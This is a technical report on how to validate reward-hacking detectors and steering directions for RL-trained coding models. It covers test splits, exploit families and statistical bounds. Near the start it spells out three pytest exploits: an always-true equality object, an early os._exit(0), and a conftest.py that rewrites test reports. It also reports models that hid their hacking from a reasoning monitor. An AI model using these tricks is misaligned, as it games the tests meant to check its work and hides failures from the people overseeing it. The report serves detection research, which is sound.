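# Testing reward-hacking detectors and steering directions after their designers have seen the hacks

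## Background: how knowing the hacks shapes the tool that is meant to catch them

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model earns its training reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It arises in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers build detectors to catch reward hacking and steering methods to suppress it, usually after they have watched a model do it. This makes it hard to test whether the tools would also work on a hack that nobody has seen yet.

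### How a grader comes to reward a hack

The grader for a coding model is usually another program, which runs the model's solution to a programming problem against a set of tests and returns a reward if they pass. Developers want a program that solves the problem, and they use the test result as a proxy for that. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true quality of an answer y to a problem x, and r̃(x, y) for the reward that training uses in its place. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model toward answers with a high r̃ and a worse r\*. A test suite returns 1 both for a correct program and for one that tricks the suite, and the training algorithm has no other information to tell them apart.

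Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a trick. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on AI evaluations by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the prompt forbade the trick or the model should have understood that it was unwelcome.

Hacks emerge through ordinary trial and error. In the algorithms commonly used for this training, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the update favors those that scored above the group's average. Suppose that, of sixteen answers to a hard problem, fifteen are honest failures and one ends the test process early with a code that means success. Only that answer earns the reward, so the update favors it. The same trick also works on the next problem, while an algorithm that honestly solves one problem rarely solves another. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*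 (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes this happening in a training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. Two such tricks, an early exit and an exception that skips the tests, spread to nearly every training environment until staff fixed the flaws that allowed them.

An *exploit* is a single concrete trick of this kind. Exploits that use the same weakness form an *exploit family*. An exploit is *RL-emergent* if the model came to use it through reinforcement learning rather than through a prompt or a set of examples.

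### Three exploits that anyone can study

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied models that learned to exploit a Python test runner called pytest. Anthropic's models and training environments are not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models, and released the environments and many of the trained checkpoints. Their environment has the same three holes:

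- The solution returns an object whose equality check always answers "true". Each test compares the returned value with the expected one, so every comparison succeeds.
- The solution ends the whole process with exit code 0, which means success, before any comparison runs. In Python the call is `os._exit(0)`; pytest intercepts the more usual `sys.exit(0)`.
- The submission includes a file named `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically. Code in that file rewrites the test reports so that failures appear as passes.

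The weaknesses differ (the comparison, the exit code, the reporting), so these are three families and not three versions of one trick.

In one setting, Golechha and colleagues used a prompt that described the holes and told the model not to use them. All four of their models learned to hack anyway, at most strengths of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. In another setting, the prompt mentioned no hacks, but the models had already learned about them by training on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. There the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Models learn about the hacks from the prompt or the documents, then learn to use them habitually through RL. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) measured how often one of the released models, GPT-OSS-20B, hacked before and after RL in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively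 Improving AI*. Before RL, they confirmed five hacks in 1,995 responses. After 360 training steps, their rules flagged 970 responses to the same prompts.

The main exploit varies from model to model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports RL runs on four other open models with the same three holes. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B settled mainly on the process exit, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the altered reports. A designer who had watched only one of these runs would have a different idea of what a hack looks like depending on which run it was.

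### Detectors and steering directions

A *detector* is anything that scores a model's output or internal state for reward hacking. The simplest kind is a rule. Ustaomeroglu and Qu search the final answer for three text patterns: a `conftest.py` file, an exit call, or an equality method that returns "true". Hu and colleagues also check the outcome, counting a submission as a hack only if it contains a known pattern, passes the leaky grader, and fails a stricter grader that calls the solution directly, without pytest.

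A language-model judge is a second model instructed to look for cheating. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. It caught 60% of the instances of the two widespread hacks when given only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given the agent's written reasoning.

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internals instead. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the probe takes as input. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers already in use, which run at every sampled token as the first stage of monitoring for RL runs with tools.

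To build a linear probe, a researcher collects activation vectors h from text labeled as hacking or honest. The probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The researcher fits the probe by adjusting w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fit their baseline probe this way, on up to 120,000 tokens of each class.

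A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting at all. The researcher averages the hacking vectors to get μ₁ and the honest vectors to get μ₀, subtracts, and scales the result to length one:

u = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The score of a new vector h is u·(h − m), where m is the midpoint between the two averages. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, with μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 1). Then u = (1, 0) and m = (2, 1), and a new vector (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the hacking side. The second number does not affect the score because its average is the same in both classes.

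Researchers can also use the same vector as a *steering direction*, adding it to or removing it from the activations while the model writes, to make a behavior more or less likely. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built theirs from 24 training transcripts. Within each transcript, they subtracted the average of the remaining passages from the average of the hacking passages. They did the same for passages in which the model declined to hack, then took the difference between the two directions. One way to apply such a vector is to add a fixed multiple of it at every token. Another is to cap the activation's component along the direction, reducing it to a threshold only when it exceeds that threshold.

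### Measuring a detector

Researchers normally test a detector on a *holdout*, data they did not use to build it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested their main monitor, a small network that reads the history of activations, on 553 held-out responses from the hacking model. It flagged a response when at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7.

| Label | Alarm | No alarm | Total | Share with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
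| Hack | 278 | 0 | 278 | 100% (true-positive rate) |
| Honest | 14 | 261 | 275 | 5.1% (false-positive rate) |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of hacks that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest responses that do. Neither depends on how common hacks are, but the chance that an alarm is correct does. If only 5 responses in 1,995 were hacks, as before RL, a false-positive rate of 5.1% would produce about 100 false alarms and at most 5 correct ones.

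Both rates change with the threshold, but *AUROC* does not. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. There are 278 × 275 = 76,450 such pairs here, so the reported AUROC of 0.997 means that the monitor put roughly 230 of them in the wrong order. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares only responses to the same programming problem. Otherwise, a detector could score well by picking out the problems where cheating is likely.

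### Three ways in for the designers' knowledge

These figures are excellent, but all 278 hacks match one of three patterns that the researchers knew before they began. Although it makes sense to use that knowledge to build a detector, it is a mistake to treat the result as evidence about hacks in general.

A designer's knowledge of the hacks first affects the monitor through its training examples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took unusual care with these because they wanted a monitor that a developer could prepare before a model starts to hack. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write artificial transcripts of hacking and of honest work, ran these through the model as it was before RL, and trained the monitor on the resulting activations. They gave Claude nothing the hacking model wrote and used none of it as training data. But Claude's instructions described the same three exploits, and the researchers disclose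 that they had already read responses from the hacking model when they designed those instructions. The instructions also varied when the exploit first comes up (early, after a failed attempt, near the end), what motivates it and how long the deliberation runs. Someone who has read real hacks would find it hard not to choose these details to resemble them. How much this helped the monitor is unknown, and measuring it would require a second set of transcripts designed by someone who had not read the responses.

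Knowing the hacks also affects how designers define the target, and therefore how they label examples. The language-model judge that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used to label individual tokens marked hack-related passages in ten of the 14 "false alarms" in the table. One has a test-report patch in its final answer, yet is labeled "honest". In another, the model's reasoning proposes to recognize the given test inputs and return stored outputs, and calls this a hack, but such hard-coding is not among the three patterns. Hu and colleagues' criterion does not count hard-coding either, though it was the main way their Qwen models passed some problems even under the strict grader. Baker and colleagues took their ground truth from text patterns for the two hacks they had already found. They note that precision measured against those patterns means little, since their judge was meant to detect any misbehavior.

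Labels can also change as researchers look at the data. Jiang and colleagues at first had a judge examine only the transcripts that passed the visible tests or changed them. An audit of the rest found failed attempts at cheating, such as emptied test files, and the wider labeling added 8,413 positives, about a quarter of the final total. This improved the labels, but it also meant that people who had already seen the hacks redefined what counted as one. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) avoided case-by-case judgment in training their classifier by labeling activations according to which of two fine-tuned variants had produced them. As a result, an honest answer from the hacking variant still counts as hacking. When people do judge each case, the line is often thin. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL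 Training Environments* (2026), a patch that works only for a property named "bar", the name in the test, is rated a genuine exploit, while a patch that handles the reported case correctly but wrongly includes one similar input is rated borderline.

The design choices are harder to spot, because each looks like routine engineering. Designers choose the layer, the threshold, how to combine token scores into a verdict, and which cases to leave out. Meek and colleagues built a direction at 16 layers and steered at layer 35. Jiang and colleagues started from 88 candidate readouts, which they ranked using only training problems. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe their alarm rule of 20 tokens above 0.7 as exploratory, so the 14 false alarms predict future performance less reliably than if the rule had been fixed in advance. They also excluded 24 responses that had no final answer but whose reasoning,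 according to the judge, committed to a hack. The exclusion is defensible because their labeling rule needs a final answer, but a deployed monitor would encounter such responses. Statisticians use the term *forking paths* for cases where an analyst would have made such choices differently if the data had looked different.

### Why a random split does not help

The usual safeguard is to train on a random part of the data and test on the rest. Here that removes none of the three influences. Both parts contain the same exploit families and are labeled by the same rule. If the designers chose the layer or the exclusions after reading the hacks, those choices also affect both parts.

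Suppose the model had also learned to skip the tests by raising an exception, as OpenAI's did. None of the three text patterns matches that hack, so every instance would be labeled "honest" in both the training half and the test half. If a probe caught the hack, its detections would count as false alarms, and it would score worse than a probe that missed it. Reshuffling the data would not reveal the error.

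Splitting by problem is better, but it gives good evidence only about new problems in the same environments. Jiang and colleagues, for example, trained on 375 programming problems and tested on 315 others. New problems, new variants of a known exploit and new exploit families are increasingly novel, and success at one level is little evidence of success at the next.

This problem differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a detector picks up accidents of its particular training examples. An overfitted detector does worse on fresh examples from the same source, so a random holdout exposes the fault, and more data of the same kind usually reduces it. A detector shaped by knowledge of three exploits may do just as well on fresh examples of those three, and a million more of them would not change what it does with a fourth. Reusing the holdout repeatedly while improving the detector (*adaptive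 analysis*) is a separate source of error, and it can arise even when nothing is wrong with the examples themselves.

The problem can arise even when the model does not resist detection. A model did develop such resistance when Baker and colleagues made a monitor of its written reasoning part of the reward and trained for long enough: it kept hacking but stopped mentioning it. Keeping the monitor out of the reward removes this direct pressure on the model, but the designers' knowledge of the hacks still shapes the examples, labels and settings.

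## Write down what the detector is claimed to catch

How much the designers' knowledge of the hacks matters depends on what they claim the detector catches. If a developer only wants to catch three known exploits on new programming problems, knowing those exploits helps, and a test on new problems is fair. The same knowledge spoils a test of whether the detector catches new kinds of hack. Developers should therefore write down the claim before anyone sees the test results, in enough detail that a result could contradict it.

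A usable claim specifies what counts as a hack, what counts as one piece of evidence, how many false alarms are acceptable, and under what conditions the detector should work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, recommends including similar details in any report of reward hacking, such as the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what is an exploit. It also advises against pooling different mechanisms into one rate.

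For example, the data of Ustaomeroglu and Qu support roughly this claim: "After this RL run, when GPT-OSS-20B answers programming problems that the monitor has not seen, the monitor flags nearly every final answer that contains one of three listed exploit patterns, and about one in twenty answers that contain none of them." A claim that drops any of these conditions is stronger and needs its own test.

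### Attempted and successful hacks

A hack can fail, as when an agent deletes a test it cannot pass but still fails the remaining tests. Whoever writes the claim has to decide whether the detector should catch failed hacks.

Jiang and colleagues labeled their trajectories (records of an agent's turns on a problem) both ways. The attempt label is positive if the final files show test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible test inputs, or a bypass of the evaluation. Call this event A. The success label also requires event G, in which the solution passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set of 12 cases:

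y_attempt = 1[A]  y_success = 1[A] · 1[G]

The choice between attempts and successes had a large effect where the agent could edit the test file. The test data from that environment contained 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes, and 80% of the successes came from three problems. Activation-based detectors trained on the success label had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99 for successes but only 0.13 to 0.65 for attempts. A value below 0.5 means a detector usually scored an attempt lower than honest work on the same problem. The success label puts failed attempts in the same class as honest failures, so the detectors had learned to treat them alike.

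Most of the successes in the training data came from the other environment, where the test file was read-only, which could have explained the result. Jiang and colleagues therefore retrained the detectors on the editable environment alone, with equal numbers of positives. One detector then scored 0.94 on attempts when trained with the attempt label and 0.44 when trained with the success label. In the read-only environment the gap was much smaller, and some detectors reached about 0.99 with either label.

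Whether an attempted hack counts as successful also depends on how hard the problem is. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports RL experiments in which models could redefine the function that tested their code. In one training condition, between 90% and 99% of responses attempted this at every level of difficulty. An attempt counted as a successful hack if the model's own solution was wrong. The share of responses that were successful hacks was 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest, because the model's solutions failed more often on hard problems.

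If the grader is well defended, labeling only successful hacks may leave nothing to detect. In the 1,300 trials of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, agents persistently attempted exploits, but none earned a reward. A developer would still want to know about these attempts, so they are usually the better target for a monitor, with success recorded separately.

Attempts need a precise definition too. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt only if the agent carried out an action whose purpose is clear from the commands themselves. Stated reasoning can support the finding but isn't required, because models differ in how much reasoning they reveal. Attempts that the agent later reversed or the system blocked still count. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes how to record attempts and successes by mechanism. A program replays the agent's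 actions in a simulator and notes each forbidden one, such as marking an order complete without evidence. It then undoes only the effects of the mechanism being tested, recalculates the score, and counts the attempt as successful if the score falls.

The three detectors examined below have different targets. Jiang and colleagues used the attempt label for their main results but judged only the final files, so they would miss a hack that the agent had reversed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's text patterns match an exploit whether or not it worked. Wilhelm and colleagues labeled activations by model version, not by behavior. The detectors' scores are therefore not comparable, even when they are similar.

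### A ladder of claims

The table lists claims roughly in order of how much they allow to change between building the detector and using it, starting with the least. A *policy* is the model at a given stage of its training.

| The detector also works on... | Keep out of its design | One independent observation |
|---|---|---|
| new problems | every response to the test problems | one problem |
| new environments | the test environment's tasks, tools, prompt and grader | one environment |
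| a later policy | the later model's weights, activations and outputs | one training run |
| a different model | all hacks produced by that model | one separately developed model |
| a new exploit family | every example and description of that family, and any rule written to catch it | one exploit family |

The order is only approximate. A detector might catch a new family in a familiar environment but fail on a familiar family in a new one. Testing each claim that matters is safer than assuming that a pass on one line covers the lines above it.

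Medicine has a similar ladder for models that predict patient outcomes. Researchers distinguish internal validation, on the population that supplied the original data, from validation at the same hospital later or at a different hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that one good result at another hospital does not make a model "externally valid", and that researchers should measure performance across many places and over time. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, which examines a model for patients with a type of brain hemorrhage, finds that the result can depend heavily on which validation data the researchers use. It recommends holding out each group of data in turn. The same method works for environments and exploit families.

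### New problems and new environments

To test a detector on new problems, designers must put every response to a given problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and found that several used the same prompt for a hacking answer and an honest one. A random split could put identical prompts on both sides, so they kept such prompts together.

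Jiang and colleagues met this standard, and their results are strong evidence about new problems. Their test set held 40,552 trajectories from 315 unseen problems, and they computed confidence intervals by resampling whole problems rather than individual trajectories. The best of their detectors that need no extra pass through the language model combines activations with simple features of the final code and tests. It reached an average within-problem AUROC of 0.997 on the 239 test problems that had both hacks and honest work, and it caught 99% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

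Both the editable and the read-only environment appear in the training data, so the result is not evidence about new environments. The hacks were also fairly uniform. In the editable environment, 98.2% of the positives changed the tests, and checking only whether the test file had changed gave an AUROC of 0.920. Across both environments, a logistic regression on 22 features of the final files reached 0.985. Anyone who had seen these hacks could have thought of such features, but the features would be of little use against a hack that leaves the files looking normal.

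Jiang and colleagues also tested a small change in conditions. Their original prompts gave the agent permission to cheat. When they removed that permission from the read-only prompt, the share of hacks fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 hacks in 4,000 trajectories. The existing detectors caught 70% to 87% of these hacks and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest trajectories. The hacks came from only ten problems, so these rates are imprecise, but the detectors did not depend on the permission in the prompt.

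A larger change produced a less consistent result. Jiang and colleagues applied two of their detectors, unaltered, to an environment in which the model writes one function and has no test file to edit. The text also came from a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the original Qwen3-8B only read it. The detector that used a learned weighting of the tokens scored 0.917, while the one that averaged the eight highest token scores scored 0.634. Cross-validation on the original data had favored the second detector, so a developer who followed the usual selection procedure would have deployed the one that failed.

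### A later policy and a different model

Wilhelm and colleagues tested their monitor on what they call "unseen" versions of a model. Each version combined the same fixed model with a different adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. They trained a control adapter on ordinary instruction data and a hack adapter entirely on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game a stated scoring rule. They trained four more adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% hacking examples. They trained the monitor using only the control and hack adapters, so the four mixed adapters were new to it.

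The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking data, fairly steadily for Falcon and Llama models and less so for Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues also compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. On the mixed adapters, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. This is useful evidence that the monitor can work on models that hack only some of the time. But every mixture contains the same two kinds of data and lies between the two extremes on which the monitor was trained. The result therefore supports a claim about different proportions of a known behavior, but gives little reason to expect the monitor to work after training on other tasks or with other hacks.

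Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran a cleaner test on a later policy. They prepared their monitor from synthetic text and pre-RL activations, fixed its weights, and then applied it to GPT-OSS-20B after RL. Across about 904,000 tokens, it separated hacking from non-hacking tokens with an AUROC of 0.995, better than a linear probe or a difference-of-means direction built from the same data. The test left out passages in which the model only considered a hack, which are probably the hardest to classify.

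The training and test data differed in who wrote the text and in which version of the model supplied the activations. To separate the effects of these differences, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained four monitors, using either synthetic or real responses and activations from either the earlier or the later model. All four caught every hacked response, with similar numbers of false alarms. Only the monitor trained on synthetic responses and the earlier model's activations could have been ready before the hacking began, so it is impressive that it did about as well as the others.

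Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied only one RL run, which trained a small adapter for 360 steps. For a claim about later policies in general, this is one observation, however many tokens the test contained. *Freezing* a detector also means fixing its threshold and scoring rule, with a dated record, before the test data exist or before anyone sees them. Their exploratory alarm rule does not meet this standard, which affects their count of false alarms but not the token AUROC.

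Claims about a different model need more care. Two models usually represent information differently, so a developer cannot simply move a probe from one to the other, and usually only the recipe for building it transfers. Wilhelm and colleagues built a separate monitor for each of their three models, so their results show that one recipe worked on all three. Jiang and colleagues repeated their study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reached 0.987 with a newly trained detector. That required thousands of labeled trajectories from Llama, and 2,506 of the 2,529 hacks in the test set were test tampering. A stricter test would apply a fixed recipe to a new model before anyone had seen it hack.

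### A new exploit family

None of the 278 hacked responses that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested came from a new exploit family, because the synthetic text had covered all three exploits. The test shows that the monitor detected these exploits in a new form, the later model's own words.

Three of the 14 false alarms weakly suggest that the monitor detects something broader. In these cases, the model had considered a different kind of "hack", such as returning −1 for every input. The monitor gave high scores to later passages in which the model explained that its answer was a fallback or would fail. It may have detected a more general pattern of giving up on the task, or it may have responded to words that also appear in the synthetic examples, but three cases are too few to tell which.

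Jiang and colleagues tested families more directly by retraining one of their detectors three times. Each time, they left one family out of the hacking examples and then measured how well the detector caught that family.

| Hacking examples used in training | Test tampering | Hard-coded outputs | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 0.968 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| All except the family tested | 0.764 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

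The detector hardly needed examples of hard-coding or special-casing, but the two are so similar that removing one from the training data still leaves something very like it. A hard-coded solution prints the expected outputs of the visible tests, while a special-cased one does this for the visible inputs and runs ordinary code for the rest. When a human checked 305 of the labels, the exact category matched in only 78.5% of cases, and confusion between these two was one of the main reasons. Test tampering is less similar to either because it takes place in a different file, and the score fell sharply when its examples were removed.

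The design of the detector also matters. After training only on the editable environment, where nearly all the hacks were test tampering, the detector that averages the highest token scores reached 0.959 on the read-only hacks, while the one with learned weights reached 0.671. In the new environment described above, the detector with learned weights scored higher.

Leaving a family out of training is still a weaker test than using one the designers have never seen, because its examples still influence the designers' other choices. The score is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of how well the detector would catch a family that is new to the designers too.

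### Thousands of trajectories, three observations

Suppose that a test set contains 3,000 hacks, 1,000 from each of three families that the designers had not seen, and the detector catches them all. For a claim about new families, this counts as only three observations, because hacks within a family exploit the same weakness and often share much of their code. Once the detector has caught 50 process exits, we would expect it to catch the next 950, so those catches add little evidence that it would catch a new family.

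Statisticians call such groups clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average score when test questions come in clusters. The formula adds a term for how closely the scores in each cluster agree. Each cluster counts as one observation if its scores agree perfectly, and the result is the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated.

A simplified version shows how quickly the evidence shrinks. Let n be the number of hacks, m the number in each family, and ρ the correlation between two detection results from the same family. The effective number of independent observations is then

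n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 3,000 observations in families of m = 1,000, a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.1 leaves about 30 effective observations, ρ = 0.5 leaves 6, and ρ = 1 leaves 3. Three families are too few to estimate ρ reliably, so the cautious choice is to use the number of families as the sample size.

The accuracy of real detectors varies a lot by type of hack. Quan and colleagues tested language-model judges on 5,021 cases. Among the judges they ran on every dataset, the four strongest were 98% to 100% accurate on cases of tampering with the reward code, but only 54% to 72% accurate on cases where a model had interfered with the surrounding system, such as its timeout settings. There were at most 43 cases of system interference, so a judge could get every one wrong and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

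The thousands of trajectories still let a tester measure precisely how well the detector does on each family. To decide whether the detector "caught" a family, the tester needs this measurement and a pass mark fixed in advance, such as flagging at least 90% of the family's attempts and no more than 1% of honest work. Each family then counts as a single pass or fail.

### What a perfect record supports

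The usual confidence interval does not work when a detector passes on every family. The results do not vary, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even after only three families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the central limit theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

An exact bound is easy to derive. Let p be the share of all relevant families on which the detector would pass. If a tester draws n families independently, the chance that the detector passes on every one is

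p × p × ... × p = pⁿ

Suppose that p were 0.3. The chance of three passes in a row would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, so a perfect record would be a surprising piece of luck. If p were 0.5, the chance would be 12.5%, which is not so surprising. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect record has a probability of exactly 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Families caught | 95% lower bound on the share of families caught |
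|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 12 of 12 | 78% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A detector that catches three out of three new families may still miss more than half of the others. To claim that it catches at least 95% of families, a tester needs 59 successes without a failure, or a test of 93 families if the detector misses one. Catching 11 of 12 only supports a claim of at least 66%.

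Doctors use a simple approximation for the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) shows that if surgeons report no complications in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on the true complication rate is about 3/n. For a detector with no misses in 59 families, this gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the miss rate, almost the same as the exact calculation. With no misses in three families, the approximation gives a limit of 100%, while the exact limit is 63%.

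How much a test result supports a detector depends on what the detector is claimed to catch. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used one response per problem, so their 278 detections came from 278 different problems. If those problems are a fair sample, the formula gives a lower bound of 98.9% on the detection rate for hacks of the three known kinds on new problems. This bound is slightly optimistic because their threshold was exploratory. The test gives no bound for new families of hacks, because the designers already knew the three exploits. Even if the exploits had been new to them and drawn at random, the 278 detections would have supported a bound of only 37% for new families.

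### Where the families come from

The formula assumes that the tester sampled the families independently from the population the claim is about. The claim should therefore describe this population, for example "exploit families that this model would learn to use in next year's coding environments". Nobody has a list of those families to sample from, so in practice testers use the ones that somebody has already found and managed to label.

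This probably makes the results look too good, because a hack that is easy for people to notice may also be easy for a detector. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 exploit trajectories, offers some indirect evidence. A language-model judge caught 82% of the hacks at a 5% false-positive rate when it could read the agent's full reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just the actions and their results. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, detection fell most for exploits that resemble legitimate work, such as simplifying an algorithm too far. People reviewing transcripts would presumably miss more of these hacks too, so any test built from known cases would include too few of them.

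Families may also be related, as hard-coding and special-casing are. If 12 families form four groups of near-copies, a perfect record supports a bound closer to 47% than to 78%. The same applies if all the families came from one environment or one training run, since they may share features that other hacks lack.

The number of families depends on who does the grouping. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, divide exploits into 54 categories. Quan and colleagues sorted the same data and ten other datasets into six. Jiang and colleagues put process exits and objects that always compare as equal into one category, "evaluation bypass", but this report counts them as two families because they exploit different weaknesses. A tester could turn four successes into 12 by choosing narrower categories. The written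 claim should therefore include the grouping rule, and the tester should apply it before seeing which hacks the detector caught.

Even the longest of these lists has only 54 categories, fewer than the 59 families needed for a 95% bound. If a detector passed on all 54, a claim about that list would need no sampling formula. But a claim about families missing from the list would still depend on how much they resemble the ones on it.

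The bound also gives every family equal weight, even though some are far more common than others. A detector that misses one family in 20 could miss most of the hacking if the model mostly uses hacks from that family. Anyone who wants to estimate the share of incidents caught needs to sample incidents from training runs, and should still report results for each family separately.

If the families are not a random sample, the 95% figure loses its usual meaning. The tester can still report which families the detector caught and missed, who chose them, and what the designers knew about each. The bound then describes what the results would support if the sampling had been ideal, and even then three successes would not be enough. Twelve would be more informative if the families came from people or training runs unconnected with the detector's design.

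## Check how detectors have done on misbehavior they were not built for

Ustaomeroglu and Qu, Jiang and colleagues, and Wilhelm and colleagues tested their detectors on kinds of hack they already knew. To predict how a detector will do on a new family of hacks, a tester has to look at how other detectors did when the misbehavior changed. Most lost much of their accuracy. AUROCs above 0.9 on familiar cases often fell to between 0.65 and 0.85 on unfamiliar ones, although a few detectors lost little.

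### Probes built from outside data

The most direct evidence on hacks that emerge during RL comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to exploit loopholes in all three of its training environments without any prompt or example that pointed to them. In the coding environment, it redefined the function that ran the tests. In a medical chat environment, patients sometimes suggested a wrong answer, and the model learned to agree because the grader gave partial credit for agreeing. In the third environment, the model wrote short biographies and learned to invent facts because the grader gave extra weight to the number of facts.

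For each environment, the researchers built one probe from outside data on a related behavior and another from the model's own responses in that environment.

| Environment | Outside data | AUROC, probe built from outside data | AUROC, probe built in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | deception | 0.84 | 0.983 |
| Medical chat | sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.65 | 0.911 |
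| Biographies | hallucination (invented facts) | 0.68 | 0.918 |

The comparison is inexact because the two kinds of probe had test sets of different sizes, with only 93 responses for the second biography probe, and because the researchers used the test data to choose the layer for the probes in the last column. These differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 0.14 to 0.26.

Training the probe on outside data from the same category of misbehavior did not help much. The medical hack is a form of sycophancy, and the probe was trained on examples of sycophancy, but this pair had the lowest score. The examples came from a model following a system prompt that encouraged a sycophantic persona, whereas the hacking model had learned to agree because agreement earned reward. The conversations also differed in topic and style, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

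The alarm thresholds transferred even less reliably than the rankings. Wong and colleagues set thresholds for the coding probe on its own outside data to target a particular false-positive rate, then measured how they performed in the coding environment.

| Intended false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

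Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are hacks. A developer who chose the 10% threshold would expect about 990 false alarms but get about 3,930. AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on any one threshold, so a test on new hacks should also report the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the developer plans to use.

These probes were tested on a new environment and a new exploit family at the same time. The researchers knew the hacks and picked outside data to suit each one, so a designer who didn't know the hacks would probably do no better.

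### Detectors trained on other collections of hacks

Outside data about reward hacking should be more useful than data about deception. Quan and colleagues tested this with six public datasets. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of them to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a transcript contained reward hacking, then tested it on the sixth. They held out each dataset in turn, with three random seeds each time.

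| Dataset left out of training | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |

The training improved the detector on five datasets but made it much worse on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks. A developer who tested on only one dataset could have concluded that the detector generalized extremely well (from Jozdien) or that it should be discarded (from School of Reward Hacks). The average score rose by only 0.036. The detector also became more confident in some of its mistakes, which raised its average negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, from 0.55 to 1.37.

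These results mainly concern new environments rather than new kinds of hack, because some kinds, such as hard-coded answers, appear in several of the datasets and so remain when one dataset is left out. The results also provide only six observations, even though the test sets contain 5,021 cases in total.

Changing the format lowered the detector's scores more. Quan and colleagues trained one version of the detector on free-form responses and another on multiple-choice questions, where the misbehavior includes agreeing with a user's opinion. Each version scored at least 0.997 on the format it was trained on. On the other format, the free-form version scored 0.445 and the multiple-choice version scored 0.492, about the same as guessing and worse than the model did before any training.

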